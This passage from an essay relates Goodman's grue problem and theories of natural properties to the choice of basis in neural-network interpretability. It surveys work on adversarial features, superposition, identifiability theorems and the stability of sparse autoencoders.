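Another question is how anyone could know which properties are natural. The usual reply is an inference to the best explanation. Scientists have used certain concepts to develop vaccines and send rockets to Mars, which would be very surprising if those concepts did not match real divisions in nature. But then we identify natural properties by their success in prediction, and only afterwards use their naturalness to explain that success. Scorzato similarly sees no way to show that "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except by pointing to its place in our best theories. He adds that people can build implausible theories entirely from natural kinds,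 by combining a crude general law with a long list of exceptions.

### Convex regions and rotations

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents similarity as closeness in a "conceptual space", where each dimension stands for a quality such as hue or brightness. Dimensions form a domain if nothing can have a value on one without having a value on the others, as with hue, brightness and saturation. Gärdenfors defines a natural property as a convex region of a domain, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A natural concept, such as "apple", combines convex regions from several domains with information about how much each domain matters and how the regions are correlated.

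Green is a single patch of the colour domain and passes the test. Plotting grue requires adding a time axis. Its region consists of the green patch before *t* and the blue patch after it, so a line from an early green point to a late blue one passes outside the region.

Convexity survives every rotation of the space. Any point on the line between two activation vectors $h$ and $k$ has the form $sh+(1-s)k$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, and

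$$Q\bigl(sh+(1-s)k\bigr)=s\,Qh+(1-s)\,Qk .$$

The rotation therefore turns the line between $h$ and $k$ into the line between $Qh$ and $Qk$, so it keeps convex regions convex. Requiring convexity therefore cannot favour one set of axes over another. It also cannot separate the cat direction from the mixed one, because a label of the form "the score on $d$ is above a threshold" covers everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is a convex region for any $d$. For the same reason, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts meets this requirement in its own activation space, although it would presumably fail in a space based on how similar people find the pictures.

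The convexity requirement does exclude scattered regions. In the earlier table with two unrelated properties, the four inputs had the activation vectors (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The label "exactly one of the properties is present" applies to (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose midpoint is (1, 1). The two inputs to which it does not apply have the same midpoint, so the label and its opposite cannot both have convex regions. Convexity in the original activation space also counts against the lookup-table maps of Sutter and colleagues, because their proof does not require the maps to keep neighbouring activation vectors together.

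Gärdenfors also requires a natural property to be a region of a single domain, which excludes some predicates that convexity alone would allow. A rotation that mixes colour with size therefore turns natural properties into unnatural ones, but a rotation within the colour domain does not. If cat and car belonged to different domains, a threshold on $c$ would count as a natural property and a threshold on $p$ would not. Domains can therefore single out subspaces, but not the axes inside them.

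The difficulty is identifying a network's domains. For colour, the test was whether having a value on one dimension means having a value on the others. Every input has a value on every coordinate of an activation vector, so by this test the whole layer is one domain. Psychologists usually construct conceptual spaces from people's similarity judgements, but a set of distances fixes the positions of points only up to a rotation and a shift.

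Gärdenfors raised the worry that anyone could choose a space in which her favourite properties count as natural. He replied that the choice isn't arbitrary, because creatures adapt their conceptual spaces through more and less successful dealings with the world. On this account, past success justifies the concepts, and convexity describes the ones that have succeeded. A realist could combine this with Lewis's view by adding that convex concepts succeed because they match real divisions in nature. That might explain why people can trust these concepts, but it would not give an interpreter another way to recognise them.

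### Simplicity and the choice of language

Green seems simpler than grue to us, but not to a speaker who starts from "grue" and "bleen". Scorzato states the problem in its most general form. One can combine all the laws of a theory, however complicated, into a new symbol, $\Xi$, defined so that the whole theory reads $\Xi=0$. Every theory then has only one short law. Similarly, one can rotate the axes so that any chosen direction becomes the first axis, where its description is (1, 0, 0, …).

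The choice of basis can greatly change how many bits it takes to specify a direction, and can reverse which of two directions takes fewer. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, an interpreter can specify a direction along one of the stored axes by giving a number from 1 to 4,096, which takes 12 bits. A direction at an arbitrary angle takes 4,096 numbers, or 32,768 bits if each number takes eight. In a rotated basis that has the second of these same two directions as an axis, the second takes 12 bits and the first generally takes all 32,768.

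One could also count the description of the rotation as part of the description length. An arbitrary rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free numbers, so using one to shorten the description of a single direction would add far more than it saved. But someone who starts from the rotated axes would need just as many numbers to describe the stored ones. Some rotations also have short descriptions. A formula gives the sign of every entry in the Hadamard matrices that QuaRot uses, so their axes are almost as simple to describe as the stored axes.

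In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that complexity theory makes Goodman's riddle less serious, though it does not solve it. A language without the word "green" makes hypotheses longer by some fixed factor, but if two languages can express the same things, the choice between them hardly affects how fast the length of hypotheses grows with the size of the problem. Aaronson held that why some concepts fit the world better than others is a question about the world, which analyzing language cannot answer. His argument helps little in comparing two particular directions in a layer of fixed size, because the difference between languages may be larger than everything else in the comparison.

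Scorzato tries to remove the dependence on language by tying simplicity to measurement. He postulates that a direct measurement gives a central value and a convex range of error around it. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 degrees, but a single reading never gives "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If someone measures the colour of an emerald close to time *t* with a slightly inaccurate clock, the range of error is one box in terms of colour and time. In terms of grue and bleen it splits in two, because the stone is grue if the true time was before *t* and bleen if it was after. Scorzato counts two versions of a theory as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and everything measurable in one is measurable in the other with the same precision. He defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest equivalent version, and holds that scientists should prefer the least complex of equally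 accurate theories. $\Xi=0$ is usually not an equivalent version, because nobody can measure $\Xi$ directly with the required precision.

Scorzato argues that a device built to measure grue directly would either be less accurate or rely on new laws and new measurable quantities, which would make the theory longer. This seems a fair answer for emeralds, where physics constrains what instruments can do. In a network, however, researchers can calculate a score on any direction from the stored values. If the values have independent errors of the same typical size $\sigma$, the score on a direction $d$ has an error of $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$, which is also $\sigma$ because $d$ has length one. The range of error around an activation vector also stays convex when the axes turn. The coordinates $c$ and $r$ are therefore equivalent to $p$ and $m$ by Scorzato's definition, and his measure cannot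 rank them. It could still rank theories that use directions to predict something, once there are data on which the theories differ.

### Patterns that predict but that people cannot see

In the examples so far, the familiar or simple predicate was also the one that predicted well. Adversarial examples pull these apart. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran the study mentioned earlier in which classifiers learned from adversarial images alone. They call any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number a feature. These functions need not be directions, so "pattern" is a safer word here. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and with $f$ scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a pattern is useful if

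$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,$$

that is, if it correlates with the label. It is robust if the correlation stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image. A useful but non-robust pattern predicts labels well on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse it.

To see whether classifiers can learn from such patterns alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

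1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph $x$ they chose a target class $t$, either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns a different class to each original class.
3. They searched, among images within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, for one that the classifier would confidently assign to $t$:
$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x',t),$$
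where $L$ measures how far the classifier is from answering $t$.
4. They stored the altered image with the label $t$.

A person looking at the result sees, for example, ordinary dogs labelled as cats. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on the unaltered test photographs. They repeated this with a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

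| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10% right on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is lower than the 63.3% but is stronger evidence, because under the fixed rule a classifier that learned from the visible shapes would call every dog in the test set a cat and get almost everything wrong. The new classifiers must have learned features of cats that the alterations had added to the pictures of dogs.

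Ilyas and colleagues also used this to explain why an image that fools one network often fools others. They trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures with the highest test accuracy.

### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies with new experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might also contain faint traces of the robust patterns that people can see. He trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten robust patterns. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so visible patterns explain some of the original accuracy in that case. With the fixed rule, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust patterns plausibly account for most of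 the original accuracy under that rule.

Another of Goh's replies, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), shows by construction that a pattern can meet the definition of useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one, much as a rotation mixes two directions. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that the definition allows such mixtures but argued that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. An adversary would flip only the useless part of the mixture, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label, and the new classifier would then fail on the test set.

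Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. He searched for alterations that change the target network's classification but not those of ten separately trained networks. With the same limit on the size of the alterations, ordinary adversarial examples made a fresh network give the intended wrong answer 52.1% of the time, and his did so 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, training on his examples gave 2.5% accuracy on the original test set, compared with 23.7% for ordinary adversarial examples. So some errors come from quirks of a single network and carry no information about new photographs.

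Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust pattern empty, because for every robust pattern there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Goodman made the same argument with "green" and "grue". So whether a data set contains non-robust patterns depends on which functions one considers, just as the number of grue-like generalisations depends on which predicates one allows.

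*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a reply by Wallace (2019), suggests that the alterations are unnecessary. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, until it got 63.1% of the test set right, and used it to label the 50,000 training photographs. He then trained a new classifier on only the 18,768 unaltered photographs that the first had labelled wrongly, and it got 49.7% of the original test set right. Wallace explains this as distillation, in which a new model picks up what an older one has learned by imitating its answers, including the wrong ones. In a more extreme test, he used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels got 91% of real digits right.

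Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed with this explanation. Suppose the first model links green backgrounds with frogs and therefore calls a horse on grass a frog. A new model trained on that mistake will learn the same link, and it will do well on real photographs only if frogs do tend to appear against green. Engstrom and colleagues added that Nakkiran's examples contradict a purely mechanical reading of distillation, because the labels there also match the first model's answers, yet the new classifier learned nothing useful. They also said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful patterns.

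The replies therefore left the main finding intact. But the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so the accuracies show that these patterns project to new cases of the same kind, not that they would hold in photographs from elsewhere.

### Alien features and artifacts

Buckner uses these results to reopen Quine's answer to Goodman. Natural selection may give people some reason to trust their sense of similarity, but no reason to think that patterns outside it fail to project. Quine judged predicates by their success and expected mature sciences to outgrow the inborn sense of similarity. A follower of Quine might therefore accept patterns that only machines can detect. Buckner's example is protein folding. At its first contest, the neural network AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such success may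 depend on complicated patterns that are spread along the whole molecule and that people cannot grasp.

But a pattern can be useful for prediction without being a property of the thing it predicts. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees set off a visual migraine, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had these migraines nowhere else in Germany, so the arc was a perfect sign of that forest on a sunny day. It was still an artifact of how his own visual system responded to the light, and nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

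He contrasts this with the plumage of certain birds. It looks drab to people, but birds with a fourth kind of colour receptor see strong contrasts in it, which may matter for attracting a mate. The contrasts are real even though most people cannot see them. A non-robust pattern in a photograph could be like the plumage or like the migraine, and its accuracy on a test set does not show which.

What counts as an artifact also depends on what someone wants to know. A lens flare is a nuisance to an astronomer, but a film director may add one to a scene on purpose. Buckner suggests three ways to make progress: finding out which design choices in a network cause which patterns, checking whether a pattern turns up under very different methods, and intervening on the pattern. For example, if changing a supposed pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, that would be good evidence that the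 pattern is real.

For an interpreter, this means that a direction may support good predictions even if nobody can label it, and that predictive success is not enough to show that a direction represents a property of the input. Quine's similarity and Goodman's entrenchment criteria would both rule out a direction that nobody can label, perhaps wrongly.

People may be better at detecting these patterns than the panda example suggests. Buckner mentions a 2019 study in which people did better than chance at guessing which labels a network would give to many adversarial images, including ones that looked like nonsense. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust patterns look meaningless on their own but occur together with robust patterns that people recognise.

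### What later experiments add

Several later studies in effect checked this with different methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust patterns. They used four kinds of training: ordinary supervised training with labels, and three kinds without labels, in which networks learned to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden parts, or remove noise. They then tested how well a linear classifier could sort photographs using what each network had learned, compared with a network trained on the original images. In the worst of the four cases, the networks trained on robust patterns kept 79% of the original performance and those trained on non-robust patterns kept 31%. For supervised training alone, Ilyas and colleagues had found the two nearly equal.

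Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training, not "real" features. Their result makes it more likely that the patterns are artifacts, but it isn't conclusive, because a training method can miss a real pattern, as human eyes miss the contrasts in the plumage. The non-robust images also came from a supervised classifier, so the comparison may have favoured supervised training, although Li and colleagues found that patterns taken from the other kinds of network transferred badly too.

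Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated the relabelling experiment and asked how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. An alteration that also changes the copies' answers probably involves a pattern in the data; otherwise it exploits a quirk of the one network. A sizeable share of the successful small alterations exploited quirks, but above a certain size most involved patterns in the data. The quirks were also fragile, since random cropping, flipping and recolouring restored the correct answer for 86% of the examples designed to fool one network only, but left 95% of the ordinary adversarial examples misclassified. This supports both Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran, but agreement between copies of one design is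 weaker evidence than agreement between different methods of training.

Other work looks for a cause inside the network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that features in superposition are not at right angles. If an activation vector is a sum of feature directions $v_i$ with the strengths $a_i$, its score on the direction $v_j$ is

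$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is the interference between features. An adversary can adjust many features slightly so that their contributions add up to a high score for the wrong class.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input, while representing up to 90 classes in a third as many dimensions. Attacks found by a standard search were nearly parallel to those calculated from the angles between directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would mean identical directions). As different networks' arrangements of directions became more alike, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98%. Image classifiers with a similar bottleneck also showed the predicted structure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, a 2025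 paper, likewise reports evidence from toy models and an image classifier that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as a sufficient cause but not a necessary one, and they present their account as an addition to that of Ilyas and colleagues. If their account is right, an attack that works on several networks is weaker evidence of a hidden pattern in the photographs, because the networks may have packed the same features in similar ways. In the small networks, the researchers could recompute the right answer after every attack, and the altered input still had the most evidence for its original class. The high score for another class was an artifact in roughly Buckner's sense, caused by the angles between the network's own directions.

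## Theorems on when the data single out one basis

Most of the philosophers' criteria could not choose between two sets of axes that differ only by a rotation. Statisticians have studied a narrower version of the problem. They assume that the data arose in a certain way, imagine an unlimited sample, and ask whether only one set of directions fits it, ignoring order and scale. If so, they call the directions identifiable. The answer depends on which property of the data a method uses.

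### Why variance does not fix the axes

Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, looks for a few perpendicular directions that preserve as much of the variance as possible. Write these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, and suppose that the activation vectors average zero. The method rebuilds each vector $h$ as $VV^\top h$ and minimises the average of $\lVert h-VV^\top h\rVert^2$. Rotating the axes inside the chosen subspace replaces $V$ with $VQ$, and

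$$(VQ)(VQ)^\top=VQQ^\top V^\top=VV^\top .$$

The loss picks out a subspace, but every set of axes inside that subspace gives the same rebuilt vectors and therefore the same loss. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that a plain linear autoencoder has even more freedom, because its reconstruction loss determines the dictionary only up to an invertible transformation.

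Textbook versions of the method add a rule that the first axis must have the greatest variance, the second the greatest of what remains, and so on. This rule fixes the axes if the variances differ, but it may pick the wrong ones. Suppose half of all pictures show a cat, with $c=1$ and $r=0$, and the other half show a car, with $c=0$ and $r=1$. The scores $c$ and $r$ each have a variance of 0.25. The mixture $m=(c-r)/\sqrt2$ is 0.71 for cats and −0.71 for cars, so its variance is 0.5. The mixture $p=(c+r)/\sqrt2$ is 0.71 for every picture, so its variance is zero. The rule therefore makes $m$, or "cat minus car", the first axis.

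Sparse autoencoders penalise the sum of absolute values, which depends on the choice of axes. A cat picture is the point (1, 0), so its sum is 1. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have size 0.71 and the sum is 1.41. At any angle $\theta$ the sum is $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, which reaches its minimum of 1 only when the new axes match the old ones, apart from order and sign. The same formula holds for car pictures, so the penalty is lowest when the axes are $c$ and $r$.

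The sum of the coordinates' absolute values can single out a basis only when the data are not round. In round Gaussian data, the coordinates are independent and have equal variances. The probability of a point then depends only on its distance from the centre, so rotating the data leaves their distribution unchanged. In two dimensions with unit variance, each coordinate has an average absolute value of about 0.80 in every basis, so the expected sum is always about 1.60. A 45-degree rotation still raises the sum for the point (1, 0) from 1 to 1.41, but it lowers the sum for equally probable points such as (0.71, 0.71) from 1.41 to 1, and the average stays the same. No statistic computed from such data can favour one basis, however many points there are.

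Data can also be uneven enough to single out a basis, but the wrong one. Suppose that cats and cars appear independently, each in a fraction $q$ of pictures and always with a score of 1. The expected sum of absolute scores is $2q$ on the original axes and $\sqrt2\,q(2-q)$ on axes turned by 45 degrees, and the smaller of these is the minimum over all angles. The original axes give the smaller sum if $q$ is below about 0.59. Above that, so many pictures contain both that the penalty selects the turned axes, which mix cats with cars.

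### An impossibility result

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends well beyond Gaussian data. They studied methods for recovering the factors behind a set of images, such as an object's position and colour, from the images alone. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate.

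Their theorem covers any two or more factors that vary continuously and independently. There are always infinitely many ways to remix such factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, but the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old. For each remix there is a second account of how the images arose, in which the new factors came first and the old ones are mixtures of them. Each set of factors can therefore be defined in terms of the other, as with the green and grue vocabularies. Both accounts predict the same images with the same frequencies, so no method that uses only images can determine which account is true. A representation that is disentangled on one account is entangled on the other.

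Rotating two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance by 45 degrees mixes them but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If each factor is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the points fill a square, and the rotation visibly turns it into a diamond. However, one can stretch each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. The points then fill the original square evenly, but each new coordinate depends on both original factors.

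If the data in this example are known to be a linear mixture of the factors, the stretching is not allowed, and the edges of the tilted square reveal the axes. Independent component analysis uses this idea to recover independent factors from linear mixtures, as long as the factors are not Gaussian. Locatello and colleagues point out that there is no similar guarantee for nonlinear mixtures in general.

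They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with known factors. Random starting points and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without looking at the true factors. They concluded that a method needs assumptions about the model, which lead training to a particular solution, and about the data, which are needed for that solution to be correct. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for structure that real data may have, so some methods might still succeed in practice.

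### The spark of a dictionary

Sparsity is one such assumption. Suppose that each activation vector is a sum of at most $k$ directions from a dictionary $D$ that has more directions than the space has dimensions. Could the same vector also be a different sum of at most $k$ directions? Wang and colleagues give the classical answer in terms of the dictionary's spark, the size of the smallest set of its directions that are linearly dependent:

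$$\operatorname{spark}(D)=\min\{\lVert z\rVert_0 : Dz=0,\ z\neq 0\},$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $z$. If the spark is greater than $2k$, the sum is unique. To see why, suppose that two different codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, gave the same vector. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so some set of at most $2k$ directions would be linearly dependent. That contradicts the condition.

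The directions $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.71,0.71)$ in a plane have spark 3, because any two of them are independent but all three are not. The condition holds if only one direction is active at a time ($2k=2$) but fails if two can be active ($2k=4$). In the second case, the point $(1,1)$ can be written as either $d_1+d_2$ or $1.41\,d_3$.

In a space with $n$ dimensions, any $n+1$ directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $n+1$ and the condition can hold only if $k$ is at most half of $n$. Most sparse autoencoders are well within that limit. Checking whether a particular dictionary meets the condition is difficult because computing the spark is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large dictionary. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes such as the largest overlap between any two directions.

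The condition makes the code unique once the dictionary is known. An interpreter must also find the dictionary, which requires varied data. For instance, if two features always occur together with the same strengths, a single direction halfway between them describes the data just as well.

### Four theorems about trained classifiers

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) asked when an ordinary classifier will represent the factors behind its data in a way that an interpreter can recover. In their model, an invertible, possibly nonlinear function maps $n$ factors $z$ to an input. A network turns the input into an activation vector $h(z)$ with $m$ coordinates, and a linear readout turns this vector into class probabilities. The true probabilities depend on the factors in the same way, through a weighted sum for each class. The classification depends on $n'$ independent weighted sums,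 where $n'$ can be smaller than $n$.

Their first theorem concerns networks with enough room, where $m\ge n'$. If training reaches the best possible result, the part of the activation vector that affects the readout is a linear function of the factors, $Az$. The reason is fairly simple. A perfect network gives every class its true probability, so it also gets the ratio of any two probabilities right. Taking logarithms, for any two classes $y$ and $y'$,

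$$(u_y-u_{y'})^\top h(z)=(w_y-w_{y'})^\top z ,$$

where $u$ stands for the network's readout weights and $w$ for the true ones. The right-hand side is linear in the factors, so the part of $h$ that appears on the left must be linear too.

This rules out nonlinear representations such as $(a,\,b+a^2)$, at least in the layer that feeds the readout. The result is possible because the model is trained with class labels, which the methods in the impossibility result did not have. But $A$ can still be any suitable matrix, including a rotation, so the theorem does not single out one basis.

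The second theorem covers networks whose number of coordinates $m$ is less than $n'$. A linear encoder then maps some changes in the factors to zero, so it gives the same output for inputs whose true probabilities differ. Under further conditions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt tested this with $n'=8$. A nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one with two, four or six coordinates, and both were almost perfect with eight or ten.

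The theorem assumes that the factors can take every combination of values in some region of their space. Strictly sparse factors never do, because most of them are zero at any one time. The theorem therefore does not apply to superposition, where features outnumber dimensions, if the features are strictly sparse.

The third theorem gives conditions under which each neuron represents exactly one factor. There must be as many neurons as factors, and both the neurons' activations and the factors must be non-negative. Within each class, the factors must be independent and follow exponential distributions, so that small values are common and large ones rare. Every class must also be equally unpredictable in a precise sense. Training must find the network with the least energy (the average squared length of the activation vector) among all those that classify perfectly and have a given amount of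 variance within classes.

The proof depends on the extra cost of mixing. Suppose a neuron's value is $z_1+z_2$. Its average square is the average of

$$(z_1+z_2)^2=z_1^2+z_2^2+2z_1z_2 .$$

Both factors are non-negative and sometimes positive together, so the last term adds energy. Two separate neurons would give the same variance within classes without this term, so the lowest-energy solution has no mixing.

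The result requires the neurons to be non-negative, because energy alone cannot fix the axes. A rotation leaves lengths, and therefore energy, unchanged, but it can break non-negativity. For example, the mixture $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ is sometimes negative, so a non-negative neuron cannot represent it. Here, sparsity and alignment with the network's own axes lead to the same directions.

Zhou and Klindt checked what happens when the assumptions fail, using small networks with five factors. They scored the match between neurons and factors from 0 to 1.

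| Condition | Match between single neurons and factors |
|---|---|
| All assumptions, with a small penalty on large weights | 0.994 |
| No penalty on large weights | 0.829 |
| Neurons allowed to be negative | 0.968 |
| 10% of factor values made negative | 0.770 |
| 50% of factor values made negative | 0.049 |

The alignment depended heavily on the factors being non-negative, which is a property of the data, and only slightly on the neurons being non-negative. The proof needs the assumption about neurons too. Together, the assumptions are sufficient for alignment, but the experiments suggest that training can also reach aligned solutions for other reasons.

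The fourth theorem is the closest to sparse autoencoders. Here at most $k$ factors are non-zero at a time, and the class labels depend on them only through $n'$ mixtures, $A^*z$. If $A^*$ has spark greater than $2k$ and the network has at least $n'$ coordinates, then the learned matrix $A$ loses exactly the same information as $A^*$ and has the same spark. Therefore only one $z$ with at most $k$ non-zero factors can produce a given vector $Az$, even if there are far more factors than neurons.

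Zhou and Klindt offer this as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders work. The explanation is partial, because uniqueness helps only someone who knows $A$, and an interpreter has to learn $A$ from the activation vectors. Their test used 16 factors and 8 coordinates. A method given $A$ recovered the factors almost perfectly, while a standard dictionary-learning method that was not given $A$ scored about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time and noticeably lower with two or three.

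### Why sparse autoencoders can still disagree

A sparse autoencoder trained twice on the same data, from different random starting points, should find the same features if the data determine them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as nearly identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. If two runs find different features, at least one of them has not found the true features, but two runs can also find the same wrong features.

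They proved that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activation vectors just as accurately from the same dictionary but activates different latents for some inputs. For example, two autoencoders could both learn the three directions in the plane, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, but one could represent (1, 1) with the first two while the other used the third. An interpreter would then label the same directions differently in the two autoencoders, because labels depend on which inputs activate each latent.

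They also proved a positive result. Two runs must nearly agree if three conditions hold:

- Both rebuild every activation vector accurately.
- The latents active on any two inputs have nearly perpendicular directions.
- The combinations of active latents vary enough, so that no two latents always occur together.

The remaining disagreement approaches zero as the reconstruction error approaches zero. The second condition is easier to check than the spark because it concerns only combinations that occur in the data.

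Nelson and colleagues then changed a standard sparse autoencoder in three steps. They allowed negative activity, added a penalty on overlap between latents that are active together, and replaced the one-step encoder with a more powerful five-step one. They tested each version on activation vectors from the language model Pythia-160M and on synthetic data made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. In the table, "overlap" is the number of latents active in both of two runs, divided by the number active in either.

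| Version | Synthetic data: error | Synthetic data: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| Negative activity allowed | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| Penalty on overlap added | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data with real sparse structure, the final version was almost perfectly stable. On the language model and an image network, it had the lowest error but also the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the more powerful encoder. They may be right, but the language model's activation vectors also may not be sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions, in which case a better encoder need not make the runs agree. In the standard version, the matched directions from two runs on Pythia-160M had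 an average cosine similarity of 0.81, so the dictionaries agreed much better than the codes.

Even a stable answer might reflect the training objective more than the network. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary must meet whatever process produced the data. One is that no latent fires only when another particular latent is firing. Small dictionaries often have a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. Larger ones tend to replace it with separate latents for letters in base64, digits in base64 and so on, instead of keeping the general latent and adding these. The condition explains why, since the added latents would fire only when the general one did.

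This is unsurprising given how the penalty is calculated. Suppose a network represents "base64" and "consists of digits" by two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. For a string of base64 digits, the penalty would be 2 with two latents along these directions, but 1.41 with a single latent halfway between them. The autoencoder will therefore tend to learn the combined latent, even though the network in this example has a general direction for base64. Dorrell also showed that, as a dictionary grows, the best solution keeps splitting its categories until every separate ray of data has its own latent. The researcher's choice of dictionary size therefore partly determines which features the autoencoder learns.

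In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two analyses by other theorists that reach similar conclusions. In one, the best sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. In the other, the objective itself leads to several kinds of failure. Shi, Li and colleagues caution that these results hold for specific models of the data and do not show that every trained dictionary must fail. Experiments can test whether trained autoencoders recover features that researchers planted in advance.

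### Why the basis affects how much data a learner needs

A linear readout of the whole activation vector can be just as accurate after a rotation, but the number of examples needed to learn it can depend on the basis. A learning method is rotation invariant if rotating the training inputs and the test inputs by the same matrix leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent from zero weights is rotation invariant, and so is a network with a fully connected first layer that starts from suitably random weights. Rotation invariance fails for methods that treat coordinates separately, such as decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, and regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

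*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compares logistic regression with an absolute-value penalty to rotation-invariant methods on problems where most of the inputs are irrelevant. With the absolute-value penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotation-invariant method, it grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs in the worst case. Going from a thousand irrelevant inputs to a million multiplies their number by a thousand but only doubles its logarithm.

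*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains that the handicap arises because a rotation-invariant method does equally well on every rotated version of a problem. If only three inputs matter in the original problem, all the inputs matter a little in almost every rotated version. The method has to handle all of these versions, so it cannot be especially good at the original.

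Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* that the handicap persists even with plenty of data. They consider $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, where $n$ is larger than $d$ and only $s$ of the inputs affect the probability of a yes-or-no label. Every rotation-invariant method has an excess loss over the best possible predictor of at least the order of $(d-1)/n$. A simple method that is not rotation invariant achieves an excess loss of the order of $s\log d/n$. With 1,000 inputs of which 5 matter, these are $999/n$ and about $35/n$, ignoring constants. The simple method is again gradient descent, but with each weight written as a product of two numbers, which ties the learning to the given coordinates.

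The inputs in this theorem are spherical Gaussian, so their distribution favours no basis. The sparsity is in how the label depends on the inputs. Similarly, a layer's activation vectors might have no preferred axes while some property depends on only a few coordinates in a particular basis. An interpreter using that basis could learn the property from far fewer examples. In a different basis, the property would depend on many coordinates and the interpreter would lose this advantage.

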